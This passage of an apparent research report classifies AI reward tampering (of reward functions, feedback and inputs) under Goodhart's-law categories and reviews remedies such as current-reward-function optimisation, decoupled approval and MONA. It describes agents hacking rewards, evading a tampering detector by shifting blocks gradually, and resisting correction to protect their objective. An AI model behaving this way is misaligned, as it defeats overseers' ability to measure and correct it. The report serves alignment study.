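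Armstrong's claim depends on a loose definition of a Goodhart failure. Manheim and Garrabrant require optimisation to cause the collapse of a statistical relationship between goal and measure. In the gridworld where an agent tampers by walking around the user, the agent does pursue a proxy at the goal's expense. But the reward never tracked diamonds, so the agent had no good relationship to destroy and only prevented a repair. On the stricter definition, at least this case of tampering is not a Goodhart failure.

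### Testing the readings on each type

The three readings do not suit every type of tampering equally well.

| Type | Causal | Adversarial | Extremal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function tampering | Good fit: the agent sets the reward or one of its other causes | Good fit if the agent is a second actor | Fits if the situation is unfamiliar, even if the reward is ordinary |
| Feedback tampering | Good fit if the agent changes the feedback, less clear if it avoids a correction | Good fit if the agent is a second actor, which may spoof or filter feedback | Weakest fit: both the reward and the behaviour may look ordinary |
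| Input tampering | Good fit: the agent breaks the link between the world and the reward | Good fit if the agent is a second actor, which spoofs inputs | Best fit: the definition refers to an intended range |

Feedback tampering is the hardest type to classify because people have to see what an agent does before they can judge it. Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out in *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* (2023) that this always gives the agent a causal path to its reward through the human. A person might approve a credible-sounding summary that misses key points, or a recommender might make a user more emotional to get more engagement. The paper discusses both cases under reward hacking and calls the result of influencing the user a kind of reward misspecification.

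This report classes the summary as gaming because it exploits a weakness in the person's judgement, and the recommender as tampering because it changes the source of the feedback. If we classified the recommender by the word "misspecification" using Krakovna and Kumar's table, it would be an extremal failure, but under their diagram it is a causal one because it acts on the feedback.

Influencing people can also change the goal. *Embedded Agency* describes a hypothetical drug that makes people care only about taking the drug. An agent that is supposed to satisfy human preferences might hand it out to make its job easier. This is a Goodhart failure if the goal is to satisfy the preferences people had before taking the drug, because the measure no longer tracks them. But if the goal is whatever people want now, the agent is satisfying it, and there is no Goodhart failure to classify. Any classification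 of feedback tampering should therefore specify whose preferences define the goal, and at what time.

### Whether the agent is a tool or a second actor

The causal and adversarial columns describe the same intervention but differ in whether the trained agent counts as part of the regulator or as a separate agent. Manheim and Garrabrant noticed this problem in the case of the teacher who changes grades, and it is harder to settle for an AI system.

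If the agent is a tool that forms a single regulator with the designer and the training algorithm, tampering is causal Goodhart, because the regulator has intervened on its own measure and broken the measure's link with the goal. If the agent is a separate actor, the designer is a regulator who uses reward as an incentive, and tampering is a cobra effect.

The causal structure is the same in both cases, because the overlooked cause that an agent changes in a normal cobra effect plays the same role as W in Krakovna and Kumar's diagram. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the normal cobra effect as a form of causal Goodhart that uses metric manipulation.

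An adversary needs a goal that differs from the designer's. An agent that had no goals before training, and that training turned into a pure reward maximiser, meets this condition because its only goal is to maximise the measure. But a mindless tool that maximises the same measure would take the same actions, so the actions alone can't show whether the agent is an adversary.

Asking whether the optimiser failed by its own standard may help with the matching. In causal Goodhart, the regulator loses something it wanted because it misunderstood the causes or lacked foresight. Ashton's simulated dog fits this description because it pressed the button on its barometer and ended up with less reward. An agent that flips the weight for rocks gets more reward. If it planned the flip to get that reward, it made no mistake and is best treated as a second actor. A policy-gradient agent that stumbled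 on the tile is closer to a tool, since training strengthened an action that raised the reward and the agent may have had no aim in taking it.

The tool reading seems right for the experiment in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, which trained two small language models with a policy-gradient method. In one condition, the reward was the grade that a model gave its own answer. On a summarisation task in that condition, Llama-3.1-8B's reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of its summaries stayed near 0.05. When the reward came from an external score, quality was about 0.20.

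In another condition, the model still graded its summaries, but the grades had no effect on its reward. These grades exceeded the measured quality by about 0.55 on average, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward. Much of the inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence, and training could have produced the rest by reinforcing high grades. The causal label is enough because these results don't require the model to have had a plan.

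The paper warns that a more capable model, aware of its situation, might inflate its grades even when they don't determine its reward, for example to influence whether people deploy it. The grades could look the same, but the model would then be a second actor with its own purpose, so the failure would be adversarial as well as causal. An investigator who can't yet tell which kind of model produced the grades can still record the causal mechanism and leave the adversarial label open.

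## Testing whether the measure itself stayed fixed

In the causal, adversarial and extremal readings, the observed reward is the measure, and the question is how its link with the intended reward broke. But an agent that flips the weight for rocks replaces one measure with another. According to the third view of how the classifications relate, the Goodhart categories don't cover this change, because Manheim and Garrabrant assume a single function M(s).

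### Scoring the outcome with the original measure

One way to check whether the measure changed is to score the outcome the agent produced using the measure in force before the agent interfered. This test is this report's own and comes from neither classification.

In the gridworld where the agent flips weights by stepping on tiles, Everitt and Hutter start with the weights the user wants, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, so the reward function is correct at first. Suppose there are one diamond and two rocks, and we count only the reward for the final step, which ignores how long the agent spent walking. An honest agent brings in the diamond. A tampering agent flips the weight for rocks and brings in everything. A third agent leaves the tiles alone, but a programmer mistakenly wrote its reward program to add the rocks instead of subtracting them.

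| Final outcome | Observed reward | Original measure | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest agent: diamond only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tampering agent: everything, weight flipped | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Gaming agent: everything, faulty formula | 3 | 3 | −1 |

The two failures end with the same board, the same observed reward and the same intended reward, and differ only in the original measure. The gaming agent's original measure already overrated the full board by 4. The tampering agent's original measure agreed with the intended reward on every board, so no gap between M and G explains its failure. Goodhart's law, as *Embedded Agency* describes it, requires at least a slight gap for optimisation to amplify.

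The error in the observed reward splits into two parts:

observed − intended = (observed − original) + (original − intended).

The first bracket is the error due to a change in the measure, and the second is the error the measure had from the start. The tampering agent's error is 4 + 0 and the gaming agent's is 0 + 4. Both errors can also occur together. If the designer had given rocks a weight of 0 and the agent had raised it to 1, the full board would have an observed score of 3, a score of 1 on the original measure and an intended score of −1, so each error would be 2.

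A change in the measure doesn't prove tampering, since people also correct reward functions. In Everitt and Hutter's later gridworld, the reward function starts out wrong and visiting the user corrects it. Suppose the starting weights are −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks. If an agent visits the user and then brings in the diamond, the observed and intended rewards are both 1, while the original measure would have given −1. The correction raised the reward by 2, which cancelled the original measure's error of −2.

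The test also misses one kind of tampering. If the agent walks around the user and brings in both rocks, the observed reward and the original measure are both 2, while the intended reward is −2. By the test, the measure stayed fixed and was flawed all along, but Everitt and Hutter count this as tampering because the agent prevented the measure from being corrected. Judging whether the measure should have changed still requires knowing the designer's intended conditions.

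### Inputs and feedback

Input tampering leaves the reward function unchanged but causes it to return the wrong reward. Suppose the camera shows four empty tiles of the goal area and the agent covers each with a fake diamond. The observed reward is 4 and the intended reward is 0. A saved copy of the original reward function also returns 4 when given the same picture. The error was therefore in the function from the start, which fits the view that input tampering is a special case of gaming.

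The result is different if the measure includes the camera. The original camera would have shown four empty tiles, so the original measure gives 0, and the whole error comes from the change. One reason to prefer this version is that Manheim and Garrabrant's M(s) takes a state of the world, but the reward function takes a picture, so M has to include whatever turns states into pictures.

This version of the test is harder to carry out. An investigator can rerun the original reward function from a backup, but to apply the original observation function, they must know what an untouched camera would have shown. Everitt and Hutter describe a similar difference for designers. A nearby computer usually calculates the reward from the observation, so the designer can inspect that step, but the relationship between the world and the observation is complex and mostly outside the designer's control.

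For feedback tampering, the answer depends on whether the measure is the learned reward function or the rule that learns it. In the expert-and-fool example, the user wants diamonds, and the agent asks the fool before gathering a rock. The function learned from the expert gives the rock 0, as the user would, and the function learned from the fool gives it 1. If the learned function is the measure, the agent changed it. But the learning rule took the latest answer at face value throughout. If the rule is the measure, the measure stayed fixed, and the failure came from a flaw the rule already had: it trusted the fool as much as the expert.

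In the gridworld version, the feedback is 0 until the agent visits somebody, so scoring the outcome with the function in force before the visit would always give 0. It is more useful to compare with the function the rule would have learned from the expert. If the user wants diamonds and no rocks, and the goal area holds one diamond and two rocks, the fool's weights give a score of 3 and the expert's give −1.

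Slow influence makes it hard to choose which earlier measure to compare against. A recommender that shifts its users' opinions slightly every day also shifts any reward function learned from their reactions. Today's recommendations would score about the same under yesterday's function, but perhaps much lower under last year's. Last year's function might also be out of date for reasons unrelated to the recommender, so a large difference wouldn't prove tampering.

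The learning rule could also be open to interference, and one could then treat the program that chooses the rule as the measure. Each time the measure is redefined at a higher level like this, an apparent change in the measure becomes a flaw in something that stayed fixed.

### Putting the reward function into the state

A defender of the Goodhart categories can take this to its limit and make the reward process part of the world. Let a state be a pair (s, θ), where s is the board and θ the current weights, and define

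M(s, θ) = R(s; θ) and G(s, θ) = R(s; Θ*).

M is again a fixed mapping. An agent that steps on a weight tile moves the world from one pair to another and leaves M unchanged. Everitt and Hutter model tampering this way, with a full state that consists of the ordinary state S_t and the reward parameter Θ_t. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition also allows it, since s ranges over the possible states of a system, and that system can include the computer that holds the weights.

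For a goal area with one diamond and two rocks, the enlarged state gives:

| Weight for diamonds | Weight for rocks | M | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| +1 | +1 | 3 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −3 | −1 |

The measure that looked perfect is right only in the first row. The gap in the other rows existed before the agent did anything, in states the designer hadn't considered. The gap is large. M and G have a correlation of 1 as long as the weights keep their intended values, but the correlation would be 0 if all four settings were equally likely on every board, because the four values of M for any board average to 0.

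The same approach works for the other types of tampering if the feedback or the observation function is added to the state. It also helps explain Manheim and Garrabrant's remark about metric manipulation, that a teacher who alters grades "simply changes M". The remark is puzzling if M is a fixed mapping. But if the grade book is part of the state and M is the grade written in it, the teacher has changed the value of M by changing the state.

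This reply refutes the claim that the Goodhart scheme can't cover tampering, but it also implies that nobody could ever change a measure, whatever they did to the instruments. This is because any physical process that produces a number is a fixed function of the complete state of the world, as long as that state includes the process.

### Corrupt-reward decision processes

Everitt and colleagues' 2017 model, the corrupt-reward decision process, does something close to this. They note that one could equally well specify the true and observed reward functions instead of a corruption function. Those two functions would be G and M under other names.

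In this model, the agent never alters the corruption function. Whether it wireheads or circles in a lagoon, it has reached a state where the observed reward is far from the true reward, so the model treats tampering and gaming alike.

Their impossibility theorem therefore also applies to tampering. If every true reward function and every corruption is possible, each environment has a mirror image that looks the same to the agent but in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r. The agent's true rewards in the two environments add up to 1 at every step, so its worst-case regret (the true reward it loses compared with the best policy) is at least half the maximum.

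For example, suppose that over ten steps the best policy earns 9 and the worst earns 1. In the mirror image, the worst policy becomes the best and earns 9. An agent that earns 7 in the first environment has a regret of 2 there, but it earns 3 in the mirror image, for a regret of 6. Its worst-case regret is lowest when it earns 5 in both, which gives a regret of 4, half the maximum of 8.

An agent that has just stepped on the rock tile can't tell from the rewards alone whether the reward of 3 is genuine. The user may like rocks, in which case the original weights were the mistake.

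Milder assumptions don't necessarily help. Everitt and colleagues also considered environments in which some states are known to be safe, only a limited number of the others are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high true rewards are common. They constructed a class of such environments in which an agent that maximises observed reward does as badly as one that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward. In the long run, both have a worst-case regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of risky states. With ten risky states, that is 0.9 out of a maximum of 1. The second agent fails because it cannot learn which states are corrupt. It settles on the state that seems best given the observed rewards, and in some environment of the class, that state has the lowest true reward.

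The agent can learn more about a state's reward if it can also observe that reward from other states. Suppose there are two states, at most one of them corrupt, and the observed rewards are 0 for the first and 1 for the second. If the agent can observe each reward only from inside the state, the true rewards could be (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1). If it can observe both rewards from both states and the observations agree, only (0, 1) remains, because any other pair of true rewards would mean that both states were corrupt. More generally, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn the true reward of any state that it can observe either from a safe state or from more than 2q states, in which case the majority of observations must be correct.

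The original-measure test uses a saved copy of the reward function, so an investigator can score the full board without relying on the weights the agent left behind. Everitt and Hutter similarly note that letting an agent consult its reward function directly decouples information about reward from the state the agent is in.

### What the larger state leaves out

A drawback of the enlarged state is that nobody can identify reward function tampering in a standard decision process, as Everitt and Hutter acknowledged in 2021. Nobody can therefore distinguish it from gaming there.

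Two stories can describe the same gridworld, with identical states, actions, transition probabilities, observed rewards and intended rewards. In the first, the tile holds a weight in the reward program, and the designer never meant the agent to change it. In the second, the tile is a bonus switch in a game, and the designer wrote a reward function that adds a point for each rock while the switch is on, without noticing that this makes rocks worth collecting. The first agent tampered with its reward function, while the second exploited a badly designed bonus.

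One might hope to find the reward function from the structure of the process. Everitt and Hutter assume that the weights affect nothing except the reward:

T(S_{t+1} | S_t, Θ_t, A_t) = T(S_{t+1} | S_t, A_t).

An investigator who looked for a part of the state with this property would find the bonus switch as readily as the weight, because both have it.

Whether an agent tampered depends partly on how someone divides the world into a task and a reward process. Two people could agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whether it was tampering. But the division need not be arbitrary, since a designer usually knows which file contains the reward program.

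The third view therefore holds only in a weaker form. The Goodhart categories can cover tampering if the state includes the reward process, but they can't distinguish it from other failures unless someone also specifies what was supposed to stay fixed.

### Formal versions of Goodhart's law

Mathematical versions of Goodhart's law describe the relationship between M and G more precisely than the four categories do, but the versions below take both functions as given, so they have the same difficulty with tampering.

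*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2023) compares a true and a proxy reward function on the same decision process. It represents a policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps. The expected total reward is a linear function of these frequencies, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of possible frequencies. The angle between the two directions measures how much the reward functions differ, and it is 0 exactly when they rank all policies in the same order.

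This picture explains why true reward can rise and then fall. An optimiser first moves straight in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, true reward rises too. When the optimiser reaches the edge of the space, it has to turn and follow the boundary, which may lower the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues found a drop in 19.3 percent of cases in experiments on gridworlds and on randomly generated and tree-shaped decision processes.

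If the state leaves out the weights, the original reward function for the rocks and diamonds is the same as the intended one. The angle between them is then 0, so the theory predicts no drop in the intended reward however hard the agent optimises.

To include tampering, suppose the agent makes a single choice among seven outcomes. In six of them it leaves the weights alone and brings in zero or one diamond with zero, one or two rocks. In the seventh it flips the weight for rocks and brings in everything, for an observed reward of 3 and an intended reward of −1. The angle is now about 65 degrees. With one of the optimisation methods that Karwowski and colleagues use, the probability of an option grows exponentially with its observed reward, and the intended reward changes as follows:

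| Optimisation | Average intended reward, six outcomes | Average intended reward, seven outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | −0.50 | −0.57 |
| Mild | Rises | Peaks at about −0.47 |
| As strong as possible | 1 | −1 |

Adding one outcome is enough to turn a perfect proxy into one that produces the familiar rise and fall. The theory can therefore describe tampering, but only if the modeller has already thought of it.

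The same is true of a guarantee in the paper. Karwowski and colleagues prove that stopping the optimisation early can prevent any drop if the designer supplies an upper bound on the angle. A designer who had left out the weights would supply a bound of 0 and never stop early. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that if the bound is too low, the result may be as bad as with no early stopping.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* starts instead from a set of proposals, such as research plans or settings for a neural network, each with a fixed goal score and a fixed measure. What happens under selection depends on the distribution of the gap ξ = M − G. If the gap and the goal are independent and ε² is the variance of the gap divided by that of the goal, their correlation is

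ρ = 1/√(1 + ε²).

When large gaps are common, selecting a smaller share of proposals than ε can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.9, ε is just under one half. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

While the weights keep their intended values, the gap is 0 on every board and no amount of selection is excessive. After the agent flips the weight for rocks, a board with d diamonds and r rocks in the goal area has

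G = d − r, M = d + r and ξ = 2r.

Each extra rock lowers the goal by 1 and widens the gap by 2, so the gap and the goal are not independent. Most of the paper's results assume independence and therefore don't apply. One result that allows dependence is more worrying, because it shows that optimisation can push the goal down without limit if extreme gaps are most likely where the goal is lowest.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption and distinguishes four outcomes as the cut-off on M rises.

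| Outcome | Average goal among selected states | Correlation of M and G among selected states |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Rises to its maximum | Stays positive |
| Benign | Rises to its maximum | Falls to 0 |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of its maximum | Not part of the definition |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Not part of the definition |

They first consider a goal and a gap that are both normally distributed with mean 0. If the goal has variance a, the gap has variance b and their covariance is c, then for high cut-offs m,

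E[G | M > m] ≈ m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c),

as long as a is greater than b. The goal keeps growing although the correlation vanishes, so the effect is benign.

The boards with a flipped weight can behave differently. If the numbers of diamonds and rocks are independent and roughly normal, measured from their averages, with variances v_d and v_r, the fraction becomes (v_d − v_r)/(v_d + v_r). When the variance for rocks is twice that for diamonds, this is −1/3, so each additional point of observed reward comes with an average loss of a third of a point of intended reward. The theorem doesn't cover this example, because the gap varies more than the goal, but the fraction is still the slope of the average goal against the measure for any two normal variables.

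In their second case, large gaps tend to go with small values of the goal, and the goal falls towards its minimum of 0. With the scale of the gap set to 1,

E[G | M > m] ≈ 1/m^(b−1),

where b now stands for the shape of the gap's distribution, and a higher b means that extreme gaps are rarer. At a cut-off of 10, the average goal is about 0.01 if b is 3 and about 0.001 if b is 4. Rarer extremes therefore make the decline faster, the opposite of what one would expect from the results for independent gaps. A designer who knows how often large gaps occur, but not how they depend on the goal, could thus misjudge the danger.

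Estimating the gap from past data would not reveal the danger of a flipped weight either, because every board in the data has a gap of 0 as long as nobody has stepped on the tile. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave adversarial players for future work.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* simulates a recommender whose suggestions alter the user's preferences, which is closer to feedback tampering. Even in this very simple setting, over-optimising the measure can harm the goal. The paper concludes that tests on fixed datasets are insufficient for algorithms that change their surroundings, because the data can't show how users will change once the algorithm is in use.

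## Choosing a remedy once the failure is classified

An agent may fill a goal area with rocks because it flipped a weight or because it followed a bad formula. The designer has to find out which, because correcting the formula doesn't protect the weight. Everitt and Hutter don't expect encryption or isolation to prevent tampering indefinitely, since a capable enough agent may find a way around most defences. They look instead for designs under which an agent could still tamper with its reward process but would gain nothing by it. In the causal diagram, each design removes a path from the agent's action through the reward process to the reward.

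### Judging plans by the present reward function

The remedy for reward function tampering is current-reward-function optimisation. The agent predicts where each plan would leave the rocks and diamonds, then scores that board with the current reward function, even if the plan would change the function. In effect, it applies the original-measure test to every plan before acting. Suppose a plan is to flip the weight for rocks and bring in one diamond and two rocks. A standard agent predicts a final reward of 3. The redesigned agent uses the current weights, which score that board −1 and a board with only the diamond 1, so it leaves the tile alone.

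The agent needs query access, Everitt and Hutter's term for the ability to look up a state's reward without visiting the state. This is usually feasible because the reward function is a program, but the program has to accept the agent's predictions as input. Everitt and Hutter trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite any part of their own code.

An agent that plans with a model can still learn to tamper, because many planners learn to predict rewards from the rewards they have received. If such an agent crosses the rock tile by accident a few times, it will correctly learn that high rewards follow, and will then prefer plans that cross the tile. Its code may look much like the safer agent's, but it predicts the reward it will receive, while the safer agent uses the current reward function to evaluate the predicted outcome.

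### Planning around a change of objective, or ignoring it

The agent chooses an action at every step, and its reward function may change between steps. It might spend ten steps pushing rocks into the goal area and, after a correction, ten more pushing them out. Everitt and Hutter describe two ways of handling this time inconsistency. An aware agent plans with the expectation that its later actions will follow its later reward function, while an unaware agent plans as though they would follow the present one.

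The aware agent plans backwards from the last step. For every board and every setting of the weights, it predicts what an agent with those weights would do, and it uses these predictions to choose its current action. If a weight were flipped, its later self would bring in rocks, which its current weights count as a loss. It therefore avoids the tile, and it would also protect its weights against accidents and attackers.

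Unfortunately, it resists corrections to a bad reward function for the same reason. In one variant of the gridworld, the expert and the fool chase the agent to give it feedback. The aware agent runs from both until one catches it, then adopts the catcher's weights and runs only from the other. Running from the expert is itself tampering, since the designer intended the agent to receive that feedback.

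The unaware agent doesn't resist correction. In the gridworld where the weights start out wrong, the aware agent walks around the user and brings in the rocks. The unaware agent takes the shortest route to the rocks. If that route passes the user, the agent receives the correction and brings in the diamond instead.

The agent would readily walk across a weight tile on its route and reverse its objective. It also doesn't look for feedback. In the world with the expert and the fool, it may wander until it happens to meet one of them, so the designer has to make good feedback much easier to encounter than bad.

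Everitt and Hutter call an agent weakly corrigible if it has no incentive to prevent the user from updating its objective. A strongly corrigible agent would also keep the means of correction working and avoid changes that are hard to reverse. The unaware agent is only weakly corrigible. For example, it could start a diamond-making process that is very hard to stop. Even if it knew that the user wanted only a million diamonds and would change its reward function once they existed, it would start the process because its current function rewards every diamond. When the user objected, neither of them could stop it.

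The learning algorithm may determine the choice between the two without anyone intending it. Q-learning updates its estimates as if the agent will always take the action that currently looks best, and Everitt and Hutter suggest that it may be naturally unaware. SARSA, a related algorithm that learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may be naturally aware.

### What the reward function must be like

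The argument that the unaware agent has no incentive to tamper depends on three assumptions about the reward function.

The function must be private, meaning that it affects only how the agent scores outcomes. This condition fails if other people can inspect the function, because the agent may then change it to win their cooperation.

The reward function must also be state-based, scoring the rocks and diamonds rather than the future settings of the weights. Suppose a cautious designer adds a bonus for every step on which the weights have their approved values. The agent then has a direct reason to control the weights, and it may block an update the designer wants to make.

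Finally, the reward function must be uninformative about the rest of the world. If the user raised the weight for diamonds whenever somebody found a new deposit, the weight would help the agent decide when to dig. The agent would then have a reason to influence how the user sets the weight, so that it better indicates when to dig.

### Learning from feedback without steering it

The unaware agent has no incentive to tamper with feedback, but it also has no particular incentive to seek good feedback. Two other designs give the agent a reason to learn what the user wants without letting it gain from a biased answer.

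In direct Bayesian learning, the reward depends on the user's real wishes, Θ*, which the agent never observes. Feedback is only evidence about them. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a robot share a reward function that only the person knows, works this way. The arrow from feedback to reward is gone, so feedback can affect the reward only by informing the agent's later actions. Such an agent can't plan to push its beliefs in a convenient direction, because for any policy π

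E[P(Θ* = θ | S, D) | π] = P(Θ* = θ).

The agent's average belief after seeing the states S and the feedback D equals its belief beforehand. Suppose it thinks diamonds and rocks are equally likely to be what the user wants, and asks an adviser who is right 90 percent of the time. The answer "rock" raises the probability of rocks to 0.9, and the answer "diamond" lowers it to 0.1. The two answers are equally likely, so the average is still 0.5. A fool who says "rock" whatever the user wants leaves the probability at 0.5, so the agent gains nothing by asking him.

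Asking the expert is worthwhile if the agent has enough time. Suppose, as before, that gathering a rock always succeeds and trying for a diamond succeeds a quarter of the time, but the agent doesn't know at the start which one the user wants and each is equally likely. Gathering rocks without asking gives an average reward of ½ per action. After asking, the average rises to ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.625. Asking uses up one action, so it increases the expected total only if the agent has more than five. With fewer, the agent gathers rocks without asking, and half of its users get nothing they want.

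The weak point is the likelihood, the rule for how probable each piece of feedback is given the user's wishes (Θ*) and the circumstances. The designer has to supply this rule, because the agent never observes Θ* and so can't learn the rule from data within the model. If the designer wrongly lists the fool as 90 percent reliable, an agent that hears "rock" from the fool becomes 90 percent sure that the user wants rocks, and gathers them. The design removes the agent's incentive to manipulate the feedback, but the measure is still flawed, so a user who wanted diamonds is no better off than with an agent that chose the fool on purpose.

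The counterfactual design applies an ordinary learning rule, which treats feedback as accurate, to hypothetical feedback. The designer picks a safe policy, such as walking straight to the expert. The agent uses what it has seen so far to infer what feedback it would have received under that policy, and it judges its real plans by the reward function that feedback would have produced. Visiting the fool can't change what the expert would have said, so the agent's actions can't influence this reward function. Visiting the expert is still useful because it reveals what the expert would have said.

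This works only if the agent's causal model is good enough for such what-if questions and the safe policy would have led to good feedback. If the safe policy were a random walk that usually ended at the fool, the agent would optimize for the fool's weights.

### Rewards based on history or belief

None of these designs stops an agent from taping pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. If the reward function takes the camera image as input, the present function scores the predicted image of four fake diamonds as 4, just as a future one would.

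One remedy is to compute the reward from the whole history of observations and actions instead of from the latest image. In the gridworld, the history shows the agent stepping on a special tile just before a diamond appears in its view, and a suitable reward function could give that sequence no reward. But the designer has to supply a function that detects the trick. Any trick it misses still earns the agent reward, so the path through the camera is harmless only if the function is right about every such history.

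The other remedy is to give the reward function the agent's beliefs about the world as its input. An agent that has covered its lens knows why it sees diamonds and still believes that the four tiles are empty, so the plan scores 0. The camera now serves only to inform the agent, which has a reason to keep the lens clear and find real diamonds.

Belief-based rewards require the agent to have accurate beliefs in a form the reward function can read. An agent that mistakes glass for diamonds will collect glass. If further training changes how the agent encodes its beliefs, the function may misread them, as with the two encodings of 90 percent confidence described earlier. Belief-based rewards can be combined with current-reward-function optimisation to address tampering with both the input and the function, but Everitt and Hutter leave open how to get the function right in the first place.

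### A test with feedback made of blocks

In most simulators, the agent can't tamper with its own reward, so researchers can't use them to test whether a design prevents tampering. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) describes a platform that removes this protection. The agent collects apples in a 3D world and receives feedback only through pairs of blocks in that world. It reads the distance between the two blocks in a pair along one axis as a number. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, while moving the other corrupts all later ones.

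The platform doesn't distinguish the types of tampering. Kumar and colleagues argue that altering the function that computes the feedback is no different from altering its output at every step, as long as the agent observes the same feedback. They also have no principled way to tell an agent that actively tampers from one that fails to keep the blocks in order, so they recommend comparing each agent with a baseline.

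Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) used the platform to test their own design in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. A supervisor gives an action an approval score that reflects how good it is given its long-term consequences, and the agent maximises the approval of each step separately. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one and asks for approval of the other. It learns only from the score it receives for the second action.

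A made-up example shows why decoupling helps. Suppose working deserves an approval of 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever feedback the agent reads next. If the agent gets feedback on the action it takes, it reads 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. Suppose instead that it gets feedback on an action chosen independently of the one it takes, and that it tampers with probability p. Feedback on working then averages 1 + 10p and feedback on tampering averages 10p, so working scores 1 higher whatever p is. Uesato and colleagues proved that, on average, the policy-gradient version of the algorithm makes the same updates as it would with uncorrupted feedback.

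The proof assumes that tampering shifts the answers to all questions by the same amount, which the paper describes as too strong an assumption for many real settings. Suppose the agent tampers by persuading the supervisor that tampering is good. Then only the answers to questions about tampering get the extra 10. If the agent tampers with probability p, those answers average 10p, while answers to questions about working average 1, so the agent learns to tamper if p is already above 0.1.

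In the main task, small apples were worth 1 and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the number the agent read ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
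| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row has nothing to gain from the blocks, so 6 percent is roughly the rate of accidental disturbance. Decoupling reduced tampering to that level in the policy-gradient version shown here. In a Q-learning version, it reduced tampering from 26 to 12 percent.

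Much of the improvement came before decoupling was added. The agent maximised the approval of one step at a time, so it had no reason to walk over to the blocks and picked them up only when its route to the apples passed them. The approval was also unusually good, because it came from a neural network trained on the true rewards. A human supervisor would have to judge long-term consequences just as well.

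Penalising an agent when a detector flags tampering can teach the agent to evade the detector. The detector flagged every episode with tampering when the agent had trained without it. An agent trained against the detector learned to shift each block a little at a time, and in 46 percent of episodes it tampered without being detected. When the rewards were out of the agent's reach, the same penalty reduced disturbances from 6 to 2 percent.

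### Removing the reward for setting things up

*MONA* develops the one-step idea further. Its name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train the agent at each step to maximise only

r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Ordinary reinforcement learning would also count the rewards the agent goes on to receive. In the causal diagram, a MONA agent has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval but none to control later states or rewards.

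MONA is meant for failures that need several steps, such as blocking a camera now to score later. In one experiment, with ten runs per method, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It got reward for the tests if they were correct, even if they covered very little. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that all had the same answer, which a trivial program could pass. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on better tests that it hadn't seen. Under MONA, passing the tests later didn't add to the reward for writing them, so training gave the model no incentive to write easy ones. Its measured reward was lower, but it did much better on the unseen tests.

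MONA's approval must not depend on what happens after the action. Otherwise, later rewards re-enter the objective, and Farquhar and colleagues found that hacking over several steps could return. MONA does not stop a single action, such as a flattering answer, from earning undeserved reward, and the agent still has an incentive to mislead whoever gives the approval. It also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't understand. The Go program AlphaGo once made a brilliant move that top players first took for a blunder, and a MONA agent would have had little chance of learning it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025 because they considered the risks limited at the time.

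*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) followed up the gridworld experiment, in which the agent should deliver one block but can obstruct the camera and score twice. Using the original data, Heath confirmed that the agent hacked 91.5 percent of the time under ordinary training and 0.0 percent under MONA with a perfect overseer. In small pilot runs with a learned overseer, the best calibrated version also produced no hacking, but the agent did what the designers intended only 11.9 percent of the time. An overseer can evidently remove the incentive to hack but lack the foresight to teach the task.

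### Remedies for a flawed measure

The Goodhart categories lead to different repairs, all of which treat the gap between measure and goal as the problem.

The remedy for a regressional failure is to correct for noise, which lowers expected scores but doesn't change which state ranks highest. If the correction halves every score, a tampering agent's 3 becomes 1.5 and an honest agent's 1 becomes 0.5, so the tampering agent still scores higher.

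Limiting optimisation suits extremal failures, since the measure is most reliable near the conditions in which people have checked it. It can also help against tampering when few policies tamper. In the earlier example, where one policy in a thousand tampers, a designer who picks at random from the top-scoring tenth of policies has a 1 percent chance of getting one that tampers. Picking from the top hundredth raises that chance to 10 percent. But if the weight tile lies on the way to the diamonds, many ordinary policies will cross it, so even very weak selection won't prevent tampering.

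A designer can also improve the measure while the agent trains. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Guerreiro, 2026) describes Dynalize, a system for tasks such as counselling and creative writing, where nobody can check quality automatically. A language model periodically reads samples of the agent's work and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and a judge applies them to every later answer. When the agent trained with the reward model alone, its score kept rising while its results on external benchmarks eventually fell. Adding the penalties allowed longer training and gave better results.

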